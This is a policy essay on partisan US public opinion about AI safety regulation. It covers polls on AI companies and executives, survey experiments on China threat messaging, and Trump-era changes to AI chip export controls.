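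Stories about campaigns using AI deceptively made Democrats more supportive of halting AI development, whichever party was accused. Democrats seem to have reacted to what campaigns were doing with AI rather than to which party was doing it. Democrats, Republicans and independents did not lower their ratings of the accused party, even though partisans saw their own side's deception as a violation of norms. Ratings of the opposing party may have held steady because partisans already disliked it so much that one more offence made no difference.

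Responses from the participants who read nothing also hint that the parties have switched positions. In June 2024, 39 percent of these Republicans and 28 percent of these Democrats wanted to stop AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's poll two years later, with Trump in office, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer a temporary ban to no regulation. The questions differ a good deal, and Jungherr and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample for this study. But the reversal resembles the one in Pew's figures, and both suggest that Republicans' lower alarm in 2026 does not come from a fixed conservative attitude towards technology.

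The experiment is a limited guide to AI policy because it tested accusations of misuse rather than endorsements, and it named parties but not Trump. People who don't react much to the other party's role in a deepfake scandal might still react strongly to a bill Trump signed.

Neither of these experiments randomised who endorsed an AI safety policy. Jungherr and colleagues varied which party had misused AI, while Toscano and Stone varied a candidate's party and measured votes, not support for the policy. In another part of their survey, Toscano and Stone showed people statements about AI from well-known figures with the names removed. Forty-four percent agreed with a passage in which Senator Josh Hawley called AI a threat to working people, and 35 percent agreed with a statement from Sacks that the government should clear away red tape to help American companies win. Showing a second random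 group the same statements with the names attached would have measured how much each name changed agreement.

Researchers could do this for Trump with real statements, because he has taken both sides. One group of voters could read that he said in May 2026 that AI needed some safeguards, another could read that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president, and a third could get no cue. Backlash would make Democrats less supportive of a mandatory testing bill after the first statement, or more supportive after the second. Republicans who follow Trump would move the opposite way.

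## Dislike of AI companies and their leaders

Safety rules would bind OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, so people may judge the rules by what they think of the companies. If a Democrat turns against OpenAI because its executives are close to Trump, and wants rules for that reason, that is negative partisanship. If she wants rules because she distrusts any company with that much money and power, party has little to do with her view, and a Republican may well share it.

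### How a company comes to seem partisan

People can infer a company's politics from its chief executive's statements, its executives' donations and how politicians treat it. Partisan dislike of a company should then raise support for rules that seem aimed at it and lower support for rules it wants. For example, a Democrat who thinks of OpenAI as Trump's ally may support a rule because it would restrain OpenAI, while a Republican who thinks of Anthropic as an ally of the Democrats may oppose a rule because Anthropic is asking for it.

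Before Trump's second term, many Americans, especially Republicans, saw the technology industry as liberal. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024), 71 percent of Republicans said that major technology companies favoured liberal views over conservative ones, up from 64 percent in 2018. The share of Democrats who thought the companies favoured conservative views also rose, from 16 to 25 percent. Republicans were five times as likely as Democrats to think less of a company for focusing on social issues, according to Axios' *More companies viewed as liberal as public sentiment shifts* (2024).

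Technology executives then moved publicly towards Trump. He hosted Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and others at a White House dinner in September 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (2026). (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates.)

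### OpenAI's reputation in each party

The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios reported that by 2026 this gap had grown to 12 points, and that the gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok had also widened. John Gerzema, Harris's chief executive, said that all the AI firms except Anthropic had "shifted to the right".

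A wider gap could mean that Democrats cooled towards OpenAI, that Republicans warmed to it, or both. OpenAI ranked 68th in 2026, the same as in Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), which would fit movement in both directions, although a rank also depends on how the other 99 companies did. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes Democrats' doubts largely to job losses, economic disruption and the power of a few companies, and Republicans' trust partly to the administration's embrace of AI. Democrats can worry about their jobs without thinking about Trump, so the 12-point gap isn't a measure of negative partisanship.

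A company can be popular overall despite a partisan gap. Nvidia, the chipmaker at the centre of the argument over sales to China, ranked fourth in The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

Only about 325 people rated each company, according to Axios (2026). Assuming that 120 of them were Democrats, 120 were Republicans, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, each party gap would have a margin of error of about 5 points. OpenAI's gap grew by 11 points, which would still be more than chance could easily explain. Harris also changed its scoring formula in 2026, but this moved the average company's score by only 0.1 points.

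Anthropic ranked 15th, with a gap of 1 point between the parties. Axios mentioned the company's dispute with the Pentagon in the same passage, but the small gap doesn't show that a public fight with Trump left Anthropic with no partisan image. Harris collected the ratings from 13 February to 3 March, and Trump attacked the company on 27 February, the fifteenth of those 19 days, so most people probably gave their ratings before they could have heard about it. Change Research began interviewing on 8 March and found the parties far apart on the dispute.

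Anthropic has no earlier Harris score for comparison because it first appeared in the poll in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Harris also asks people to rate only companies they already know. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters from 13 to 20 March and found that 47 percent had heard of Anthropic, with Democrats 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have done so. Many Republicans who first heard of the company when Trump denounced it could not have rated it for Harris, so the 2027 ratings will be a much better test.

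### What Musk's politics did to Tesla and SpaceX

Americans' views of the chief executive Elon Musk divided along party lines as he took sides in politics. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, spent about $300 million on Republican candidates in the 2024 election and then led Trump's Department of Government Efficiency. NBC polls found that the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28 percent in August 2021 to 92 percent in March 2025. Over the same period, the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30 to 75 percent.

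*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly county registrations of new electric and hybrid cars to estimate how much Elon Musk's politics reduced Tesla's sales. After Musk bought Twitter, Tesla's sales weakened most in Democratic counties, as we would expect if his politics put Democrats off. But a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't measure the effect, because Democratic counties had been turning to Tesla faster than Republican ones before the purchase.

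Gillingham and colleagues also compared Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, to check whether Democrats had lost interest in such cars generally. They found a shift away from Tesla in particular, which was larger where more people voted Democratic. They estimated that without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 67 to 83 percent more cars between October 2022 and April 2025, or 1 to 1.26 million more. The estimate assumes that other reasons to avoid Tesla, such as its lack of new models, affected Democrats and Republicans equally.

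Tesla's reputation also fell, from 8th in the Axios Harris poll in 2021 to 63rd in 2024 and 95th in 2025, and SpaceX dropped sharply in 2025 (Axios, 2025). *Liberals are less willing to buy Teslas than other electric vehicles* (Flores, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) links liberals' reluctance to their opinions of Musk. CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025) reports no notable increase in conservatives' plans to buy a Tesla, so Republicans did not make up for the lost Democrats.

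Republican goodwill toward Musk and Tesla seems to have depended partly on Trump. After he and Musk fell out in 2025, Republicans were 11 points less likely to consider a Tesla than in April, according to an industry survey in Hoffman (2025), *Consumer perception of Tesla plummets among both Democrats and Republicans*. However, AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025) found that the public's view of Musk changed little during the feud. A bad reputation can also improve quickly. Tesla was one of the biggest gainers in the 2026 Harris ratings.

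People who turned against Tesla mostly did not turn against electric cars. Gillingham and colleagues found that buyers replaced Teslas almost one for one with other electric and hybrid cars, which raised rival makers' sales by 17 to 22 percent. PsyPost's *Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* describes a survey by Flores and colleagues in which liberals did become somewhat less willing to buy any electric car. But purchases are better evidence than stated intentions, so the damage to the whole category was probably small. This matters for AI policy because a Democrat who comes to dislike Altman may likewise switch from ChatGPT to Claude and think no worse of AI in general. The analogy is loose, though, because buying a car is expensive and supporting a new law costs her nothing.

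### Most AI executives are little known

Musk is also far more famous than the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults from 21 to 23 April. The table also includes the pollster's results for Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk.

| Executive | Not familiar | Neutral | Unfavourable | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
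| Elon Musk | 2% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| Sam Altman | 31% | 24% | 28% | 18% |
| Jensen Huang | 45% | 25% | 12% | 18% |
| Dario Amodei | 50% | 24% | 13% | 12% |

More than half of Americans had no view of Altman, and about three-quarters had none of Amodei. Morning Consult got a similar result in December 2025, when it polled 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. Forty-four percent had no opinion of Altman, while 30 percent viewed him unfavourably and 26 percent favourably. Only 18 percent had no opinion of Zuckerberg, whom 49 percent viewed unfavourably and 34 percent favourably.

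Dislike of Altman or Amodei can't explain why large majorities want AI rules, since most people don't dislike either man. Amodei probably became better known in September 2026, when he called for slower development. Musk is famous enough to provoke a reaction, but Alvarez and colleagues found that only 15 percent of voters had heard of his AI company, xAI. Some companies are better known than their leaders, and 74 percent had heard of OpenAI.

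People can also resent "Big Tech" without knowing who runs the companies. In the Morning Consult poll, 61 percent said technology companies had too much influence in Washington, and 54 percent said the Trump administration was too close to them. Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, 49 percent chose Big Tech and only 13 percent chose workers, consumers or families. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told Axios that Americans were "getting ready to blame Trump" (*Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*).

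Fifty-four percent of respondents thought the administration was too close to Big Tech. The published results are not broken down by party, but Democrats made up 38 percent of the sample. Even if all of them held this view, independents and Republicans must account for at least 16 of the 54 points. Some of the criticism is therefore probably about the companies' power rather than dislike of Trump, though independents may dislike him too.

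### Partisan dislike and shared distrust

A tech leader's low overall rating doesn't show whether partisanship is the cause. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reports a survey of 5,086 adults taken just after Trump returned to office. Eighty-five percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans viewed Musk unfavourably, a gap of 61 points. The parties were much closer on Zuckerberg, at 76 and 60 percent, a gap of 16 points. Yet more adults overall viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably (67 percent) than Musk (54 percent).

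Shared distrust extends to technology companies' political power. In 2024, 78 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that social media companies had too much political power, up from 72 percent in 2020. The increase was mostly among Democrats.

AI companies have since become major political donors. OpenAI's president and investors fund Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants looser rules than its rival, Public First, whose donors include Amodei. (Politico's pollster is also called Public First.) *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York Democratic primary. Someone who dislikes AI money in politics has reason to distrust both networks, including Public First, which wants more regulation.

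In a Politico poll of 2,035 adults from 11 to 14 April 2026, people were much less likely to choose a hypothetical candidate backed by a group seeking looser AI rules than one backed by a group seeking stricter rules (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026, *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*). Similar shares of Harris voters (49 percent) and Trump voters (46 percent) said that AI was developing too quickly.

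The choice between candidates doesn't show whether voters dislike super PAC money itself or the goal it serves. A voter who wants strict AI rules would prefer the candidate whose backers want them, even if she had no objection to super PACs. Candidates backed by an environmental group also did better than those whose backers wanted looser AI rules, so people don't seem to reject all outside money. Respondents did express general unease in a separate question, where 41 percent said special interests had too much influence over politics and 23 percent said they had the right amount.

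In April, few people knew about the AI industry's election spending. Doherty and colleagues found that 9 percent had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association, and that the most common guess for the biggest spender in the midterms was the oil and gas industry. Anger about the AI industry's spending therefore can't have been an important reason for supporting AI rules at that point.

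Dislike of AI companies may have mattered more by October. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which voters objected more to AI campaign money than to money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts thought the networks had noticed the industry's unpopularity. But safe seats also appeal to donors who want friends in Congress, because the winners are predictable.

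Democrats saw an opportunity in this shared distrust. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones that ran advertisements about technology companies between July and October. Many of the Democratic advertisements linked a Republican opponent to technology donors, tax breaks or the cost of data centres. The group wants Democrats to campaign this way, and its search terms included "data center" and "kids online", so the count is weak evidence on the issue of testing advanced models. But it shows that Democratic campaigns expected ties to the companies to hurt Republicans with voters.

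### Whether dislike of companies leads to support for rules

Partisan dislike and shared distrust would probably lead to different opinions on regulation. If partisan dislike drives opinion, Democrats would want tougher rules for OpenAI than for Anthropic, Republicans would want the reverse, and both would change their minds when a company changes sides. If shared distrust drives it, most people in both parties would want the same rules for every company, regardless of whom its executives support, and would oppose letting companies set their own standards.

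No survey described here links a company's partisan image to support for regulating it. Harris did not report how people who disliked OpenAI felt about rules, and the AI Policy Institute asked about rules without asking people to rate the companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a better design. It drew on a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine trust in AI companies and trust in government as separate possible influences on support for slowing AI development. A pollster could repeat this and name OpenAI and Anthropic individually.

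Distrust of companies may not lead people to support regulation. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high trust in technology firms supported AI regulation slightly more than people with low trust, by 0.13 points on a 7-point scale. The difference is small enough that it may be due to chance, and it could differ in the United States alone. But if distrust were a strong reason to want regulation, people with low trust should have been clearly more supportive.

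Older polls on regulating technology companies suggest that people also consider who would do the regulating. HispanicAd's *Most Americans say social media companies have too much power* (2020), a reprint of a Pew report, found that 48 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats wanted more regulation in 2020. Democratic support had fallen by 11 points since 2018, while Trump was president. Pew Research Center found that support among all adults then fell from 56 percent in April 2021 to 44 percent in 2022, with a sharp decline among conservative Republicans. Republicans still thought the companies favoured liberals, and even more of them thought so in 2024 than in 2018. But Biden had replaced Trump as president, and conservatives who distrusted Silicon Valley may have distrusted his regulators more.

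Democrats in 2026 face the same conflict, because rules on AI companies would give more power to Trump's government. Most of them seem willing to accept that. In AIPI's June poll (*AI Toplines*, 2026), 67 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to set AI safety standards and check that companies met them, while 23 and 25 percent preferred to leave this to the companies. Since 94 percent of the same Democrats disapproved of Trump's performance, at least 61 percent of Democrats (67 + 94 − 100) disapproved of him but still wanted his government to set the standards.

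## China and support for racing

In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). That 20-point gap compares with a 7-point gap in *Trump and AI*, where the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between safety and innovation without naming a rival country.

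Describing AI development as a race with China gives Americans a rival to dislike that belongs to neither party. If Democrats and Republicans are equally wary of China, warnings about Chinese AI should shift their views in the same direction, whoever gives the warnings. But Trump is the most prominent person who talks about winning the race, so Democrats' dislike of him may lead them to discount the warnings or even turn against racing.

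### Who wants America to lead

In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 86 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats called American leadership at least somewhat important. The parties disagree more about how important it is than about whether it is important.

Age divides Americans more than party does on this question. Fifty-six percent of people aged 65 and over called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Men were 14 points more likely than women to say so. Republicans tend to be older and are more often men, so age and sex probably account for part of the 20-point gap between the parties.

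Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was more advanced in AI (43 percent to 30 percent), so a belief that America is ahead does not explain why Democrats are less interested in leading. Some may doubt that the race is worth winning. Sixty percent of Democrats expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, compared with 45 percent of Republicans.

Trump has talked about American AI dominance so often that some Democrats may have thought the question was about his programme. Answers from Biden's presidency would help to check this. If Democrats cared more about leading in AI at that time, Trump would be a likely reason for the change.

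### How the wording changes the answer

People can tell a pollster that their country should lead in AI without giving anything up. Questions about what they would give up for that lead are more informative, but the answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes the choice.

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, but most Republicans also preferred the careful approach. A voter could choose the careful approach while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway.

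In a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026, a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if the rules might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 the firm had asked about a vaguer risk, that American companies might become less competitive globally, and a majority in each party chose stricter rules.

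Support was weaker in a September 2026 Politico poll that asked about slowing down AI. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that the public was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Slowing down is a bigger step than adding rules, which may explain the difference from Change Research's result. Politico published the poll three days after Trump rejected a slowdown, so it is unclear whether his remarks had time to influence the answers.

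A poll question can also present China itself as the safety risk. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, describes such a question in *AI Development* (2024). The pollsters first told people that slowing American AI could let China and its Communist Party take the lead. They then asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, rapid AI development at home or Chinese leadership in AI. More people chose Chinese leadership. Someone who wanted mandatory safety tests could consistently give that answer, because the question did not mention tests.

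Supporters and opponents of regulation can each find a result they like in these polls. The polls provide little evidence about partisanship, because the policy, its downside and the date all differed between them. For a cleaner comparison, pollsters could ask a random half of the sample about safety tests that might slow American companies, and ask the other half the same question with a warning that China might then overtake those companies.

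People who choose safety may still care about competition with China. In Change Research's 2025 survey, majorities in both parties also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, and they chose safety over these goals only when they had to choose.

### Feelings about China are drifting apart

China can unite the parties only if both see it as a threat, and fewer Democrats now do. Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) reports that 44 percent of Republicans and 14 percent of Democrats called China an enemy in a January 2026 Pew survey. The Democratic figure was 28 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025, according to NextShark's *Americans' views on China soften after years of record negativity* (2026). Most Democrats now call China a competitor. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026)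 reports that Americans' confidence in Xi Jinping has roughly doubled since 2023.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation that polls Americans on foreign policy, found the same division. In July 2025 it concluded that the public's bipartisan embrace of competition with China "no longer holds" (*Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition*, 2025). Republicans still wanted to limit China's rise and reduce trade, while Democrats had moved towards cooperation. The parties' ratings of their feelings towards China were 16 points apart, the largest gap in half a century (The Star, *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens*, 2026).

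Democrats may have warmed to China partly because they dislike Trump, who has fought a trade war with it. But Americans' opinion of China was lowest in 2023, so it may have begun to recover before he returned to office. Tariffs also raise prices, which gives people a reason to want better relations with China whatever they think of Trump.

Independents' answers also suggest that Democrats are not simply reacting against Trump. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that among both Democrats and independents, 44 percent called China a critical threat and 66 percent favoured friendly cooperation. Among Republicans, 66 percent called China a critical threat and only about a third favoured friendly cooperation. But many independents also dislike Trump, so the comparison does not rule out a reaction against him.

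Americans' worry about Chinese AI may be mostly worry about China. RAND, a policy research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025 and reported the results in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). On a scale from 0 to 10, 38 percent put their concern about China taking the lead in AI at 10. When asked how important American leadership is, 37 percent gave the highest score.

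After controlling for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that the worry comes from broader views about competing with China, and that support for American leadership has more to do with the opportunities people see in AI.

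That interpretation is reasonable but indirect, since it rests on familiarity with AI and not on how people felt about China. If it is right, Democrats who have warmed to China should also have become less worried about Chinese AI. The race argument would then persuade fewer of them, even when someone other than Trump makes it. Dislike of Trump could still play a part if it was one reason they warmed to China.

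### The same warning from Trump, Biden or experts

Many scholars have argued that a foreign enemy unites a divided country. In 2012, Bafumi and Parent predicted that American polarization would gradually decline as China became a rival of equal strength. Myrick (2021) tested the idea on 2,500 American adults in June 2019, during Trump's first term.

A random fifth of respondents read nothing about China. The rest read a warning that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and that China was expanding its military, spying on Americans and capable of cyberattacks on power grids. Half of these readers saw the warning credited to nonpartisan experts and half to the Trump administration. All respondents then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that China posed a threat to the United States.

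Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* (2025), repeated the experiment and reported Myrick's averages for people who had read nothing, which were 4.2 for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. The gap was about a third of that size when experts gave the warning and twice that size when Trump's administration did:

- No warning: 4.7 − 4.2 = 0.5 points
- Warning from experts: 0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.2 points
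- Warning from the Trump administration: 0.5 × 2 = 1 point

The partisan gap in perceived threat from China was wider under Trump's name because Republicans saw China as a greater threat when his administration gave the warning than when experts did. The change of messenger had no detectable effect on Democrats, so the result looks more like Republican loyalty than Democratic backlash. Trump's name also roughly doubled the partisan gap on whether using military force against China was acceptable, adding about nine percentage points.

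Yeung and Xu ran their version in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. They preregistered it, which means they recorded how they would analyse the results before collecting them. They kept a group that read nothing and added a group that read a warning from the Biden administration, which had described China in much the same way as Trump's. Participants then used a 5-point scale to rate four policies:

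- higher military spending
- limits on scientific exchange with China
- much less trade with China, even if prices rose for American consumers
- financial support for American companies in strategic industries

Trump's warning did not lower Democrats' support for these policies, and Biden's did not lower Republicans', so there was no sign that people recoiled from the other party's warning. Yeung and Xu's 24 estimates, one for each combination of warning, policy and party, were all positive, though many were too small to rule out chance. One strong Democrat wrote that they distrusted most of what came from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

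The table shows the average change across the four policies, calculated from Yeung and Xu's estimates.

| Who gave the warning | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trump administration | +0.11 | +0.22 |
| Nonpartisan experts | +0.26 | +0.13 |

Each party moved about half as far when the warning came from the other side's administration as when it came from its own. This suggests that people discount an opponent's warning without rejecting it, but the difference may be due to chance. These estimates control for characteristics such as age, ideology and nationalism. Without those controls, Democrats' response to Trump rises to 0.16 points and their response to Biden to 0.21, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

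Yeung and Xu also checked whether each warning affected one party more than the other. Only one of the 12 differences was statistically significant. Biden's warning raised Democrats' support for limiting scientific exchange by 0.24 points more than Republicans'. This narrowed the gap between the parties, because Democrats had started less supportive.

Agreeing about China did not make partisans like each other any better. Yeung and Xu measured hostility to the other party with thermometer ratings, personal traits, trust and social distance, and found no measurable drop in hostility on any of them. Myrick had found no reliable fall in affective polarization either. Schwartz and Tierney used more vivid warnings in *Us And Them* (2025), but these reduced polarization only when people also learned that leaders of both parties agreed about the danger.

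### Why 2019 and 2023 differed

Yeung and Xu think Trump's name mattered less in 2023 because the parties had largely come to agree about China. Among people who read no warning, Democrats rated the threat from China 5.1 on average and Republicans rated it 5.7, about a point higher than in 2019. People who already believe something have little reason to doubt it when an opponent says it. These high ratings also left less room for a warning to raise them, and none of the warnings measurably did.

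Myrick also asked about more aggressive steps than Yeung and Xu did, including covert action and military force, and people may be more willing to trust an opponent about trade than about war. Yeung and Xu thought this was unlikely to be the reason, because the parties started about as far apart on the policies in their experiment as on those in Myrick's. Trump was also president in 2019 but not in 2023. People may hear a sitting president's warning as a request to support what he is about to do, while agreeing with a former president commits them to much less.

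Under both explanations, the 2023 result may not hold now, because Trump is president again and the agreement about China that Yeung and Xu relied on has weakened. If Yeung and Xu are right about why the parties moved together, Trump's warnings should divide people more in 2026 than they did in 2023, and the result should be closer to Myrick's.

### Accepting restrictions because of China

Politicians who warn about China often want new policies in response, such as a ban on Chinese apps or more power for the government. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) used an experiment to study whether people accept such restrictions more readily when the warning comes from their own side. YouGov interviewed 3,281 adults in October 2023. All read a warning based on Myrick's, credited to a nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank.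 They then answered six questions about restrictions, from inspecting social media to limiting immigration from countries such as China.

The clearest sign of backlash came when people were asked whether they would support a politician who wanted to ban certain social media platforms for national security. The table gives average support on a 7-point scale.

| Source of the warning | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
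|---|---|---|---|
| Nonpartisan think tank | 4.23 | 4.87 | 0.64 |
| Democratic-leaning think tank | 4.25 | 4.45 | 0.20 |
| Republican-leaning think tank | 4.09 | 4.69 | 0.61 |

Republicans' support was 0.42 points lower when the warning came from a Democratic-leaning think tank than when it came from a nonpartisan one. Democrats' support hardly differed. The Democratic label therefore narrowed the gap between the parties by reducing Republicans' support for a policy they had favoured more than Democrats did. A researcher who looked only at the size of the gap would have mistaken this for growing agreement.

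Results on the other questions were mixed, and the paper does not claim to have shown that people give up more freedom for their own side. Of 12 comparisons between the parties' reactions to a partisan label, three were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce 0.6 on average (12 × 0.05), so some of the differences may be real, but the three did not form the pattern expected from the theory. Think tanks are also much weaker party cues than presidents. Because everyone read a warning, the experiment can't show whether warning people about China made them more willing to accept restrictions.

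One of the three concerned whether the president should be allowed to ignore Supreme Court decisions on national security. Biden was in office at the time. After reading a warning labeled with either party, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to allow this. The paper suggests that reminders of party lead people to accept restrictions when their own side holds power and to resist them when it doesn't. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, so it needs to be tested with new data. If it is right, Democrats in 2026 could take the Chinese threat seriously and still refuse to give Trump new powers to win the AI race.

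### Messages about an AI arms race

All three of those experiments concerned China in general. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested messages about AI itself in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race and investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Some people read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

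- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior National Security Council official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race. They also said whether the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

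Only the article that quoted Musk detectably changed opinion, lowering agreement with investing more in military AI by 27 percent. The article that urged America to stay ahead had no clear effect, perhaps because everyone, including the comparison group, had already read that an arms race was under way. The experiment therefore can't show how people would have answered without any race framing.

Each article had a different speaker, so Musk's reputation may have mattered as much as his argument. The results therefore don't establish that warnings about racing persuade people while calls to race do not. Hawking's article also warned of a catastrophic war, but it had no detectable effect. Perhaps people found Musk more convincing on technology, or the appeal to common humanity weakened Hawking's warning. The two articles' true effects may also have been closer than they appeared, because detecting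 an effect for only one doesn't prove that they differ. Zhang and Dafoe would have needed to pair each argument with each speaker to separate the effects of the two.

When Zhang and Dafoe published their results, Musk had not yet become a major Republican donor or worked for Trump. Today the same quote might persuade Republicans and put off Democrats, even though its argument is closer to what many Democrats believe. The published results are for the public as a whole, so they don't show whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently at the time.

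The experiment also showed that people did not see racing and cooperation as opposites. Across all participants, the correlation between their answers to the two statements was only −0.05, so someone who wanted more military AI was almost as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. A Democrat who rejects Trump's talk of dominance may therefore still want America to stay ahead. On average, participants put the likelihood of America and China working together at 48 percent for making AI systems follow human values and 40 percent for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties.

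### A shared rival or a disliked messenger

The evidence so far suggests that Americans treat China as a shared rival more than they take the opposite side from politicians they dislike. In 2023, warnings attributed to Trump and Biden moved members of both parties in the same direction, and even in 2019 Trump's warning did not make Democrats less worried about China. The main evidence of backlash is that Republicans reacted against a Democratic think tank on one of six questions.

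But Republicans are three times as likely as Democrats to call China an enemy, and they responded more strongly in 2019 when Trump gave the warning. These differences could account for much of the 20-point gap on American AI leadership without any backlash among Democrats. Dislike of Trump may also widen the gap, either by making Democrats discount what he says or by having softened their view of China over several years. There is not yet solid evidence for either effect.

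No experiment described here tested a warning about Chinese AI during Trump's second term. Researchers could test one by randomly assigning people to read either nothing or a warning that China may overtake the United States in AI, credited to the Trump administration, Democratic leaders in Congress or nonpartisan experts. They should use the same text for every messenger and record how people rate Trump and China beforehand. Afterwards, they should ask whether Congress should require safety tests even if they slow American companies down.

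This design would distinguish discounting from backlash among Democrats. If they discount Trump's warning, it should reduce their support for the tests less than the experts' warning does, or not at all. If they react against him, those who read his warning should support the tests more than those who read nothing.

The study would need a large sample. In Yeung and Xu's experiment, the difference between the parties' reactions to a warning had a margin of error of about 0.22 points on the 5-point scale. Halving that margin would require about 13,000 Democrats and Republicans, four times as many as in that experiment.

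Another group could read a statement in which Trump plays down the Chinese threat, which would be plausible because he has favoured selling chips to China. If Democrats became more eager to race after reading it, hostility to Trump could explain the change, but hostility to China could not.

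## Export controls on AI chips

Chip sales to China come close to a real-life version of that test. Biden restricted the sales, Trump relaxed the restrictions in 2025, and Democratic leaders attacked him for it. Democrats who take the opposite side from Trump therefore now have a reason to support export controls.

### How Trump changed course

Export controls did not begin as a partisan dispute. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, describes Trump's first administration and Biden's as following much the same policy, each barring the export of more and more sensitive technology to China. Biden's rules of October 2022 extended the controls to the most powerful AI chips. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with the limits and could be sold in China.

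In April 2025, Trump's government blocked the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock. The government reversed the decision in July. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from China in return for export licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack".

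A bigger change came in December 2025, when Trump approved sales to China of the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, in exchange for a 25 percent government cut of the revenue. He did not approve sales of the newer Blackwell chips. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* the next day, the analyst Chris McGuire, who opposed the decision, said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China. DW reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long lobbied the White House to drop Biden's limits. Improve the News Foundation's *Trump approves Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* reports that the Commerce Department's revised policy requires security procedures and proof that American buyers have enough chips.

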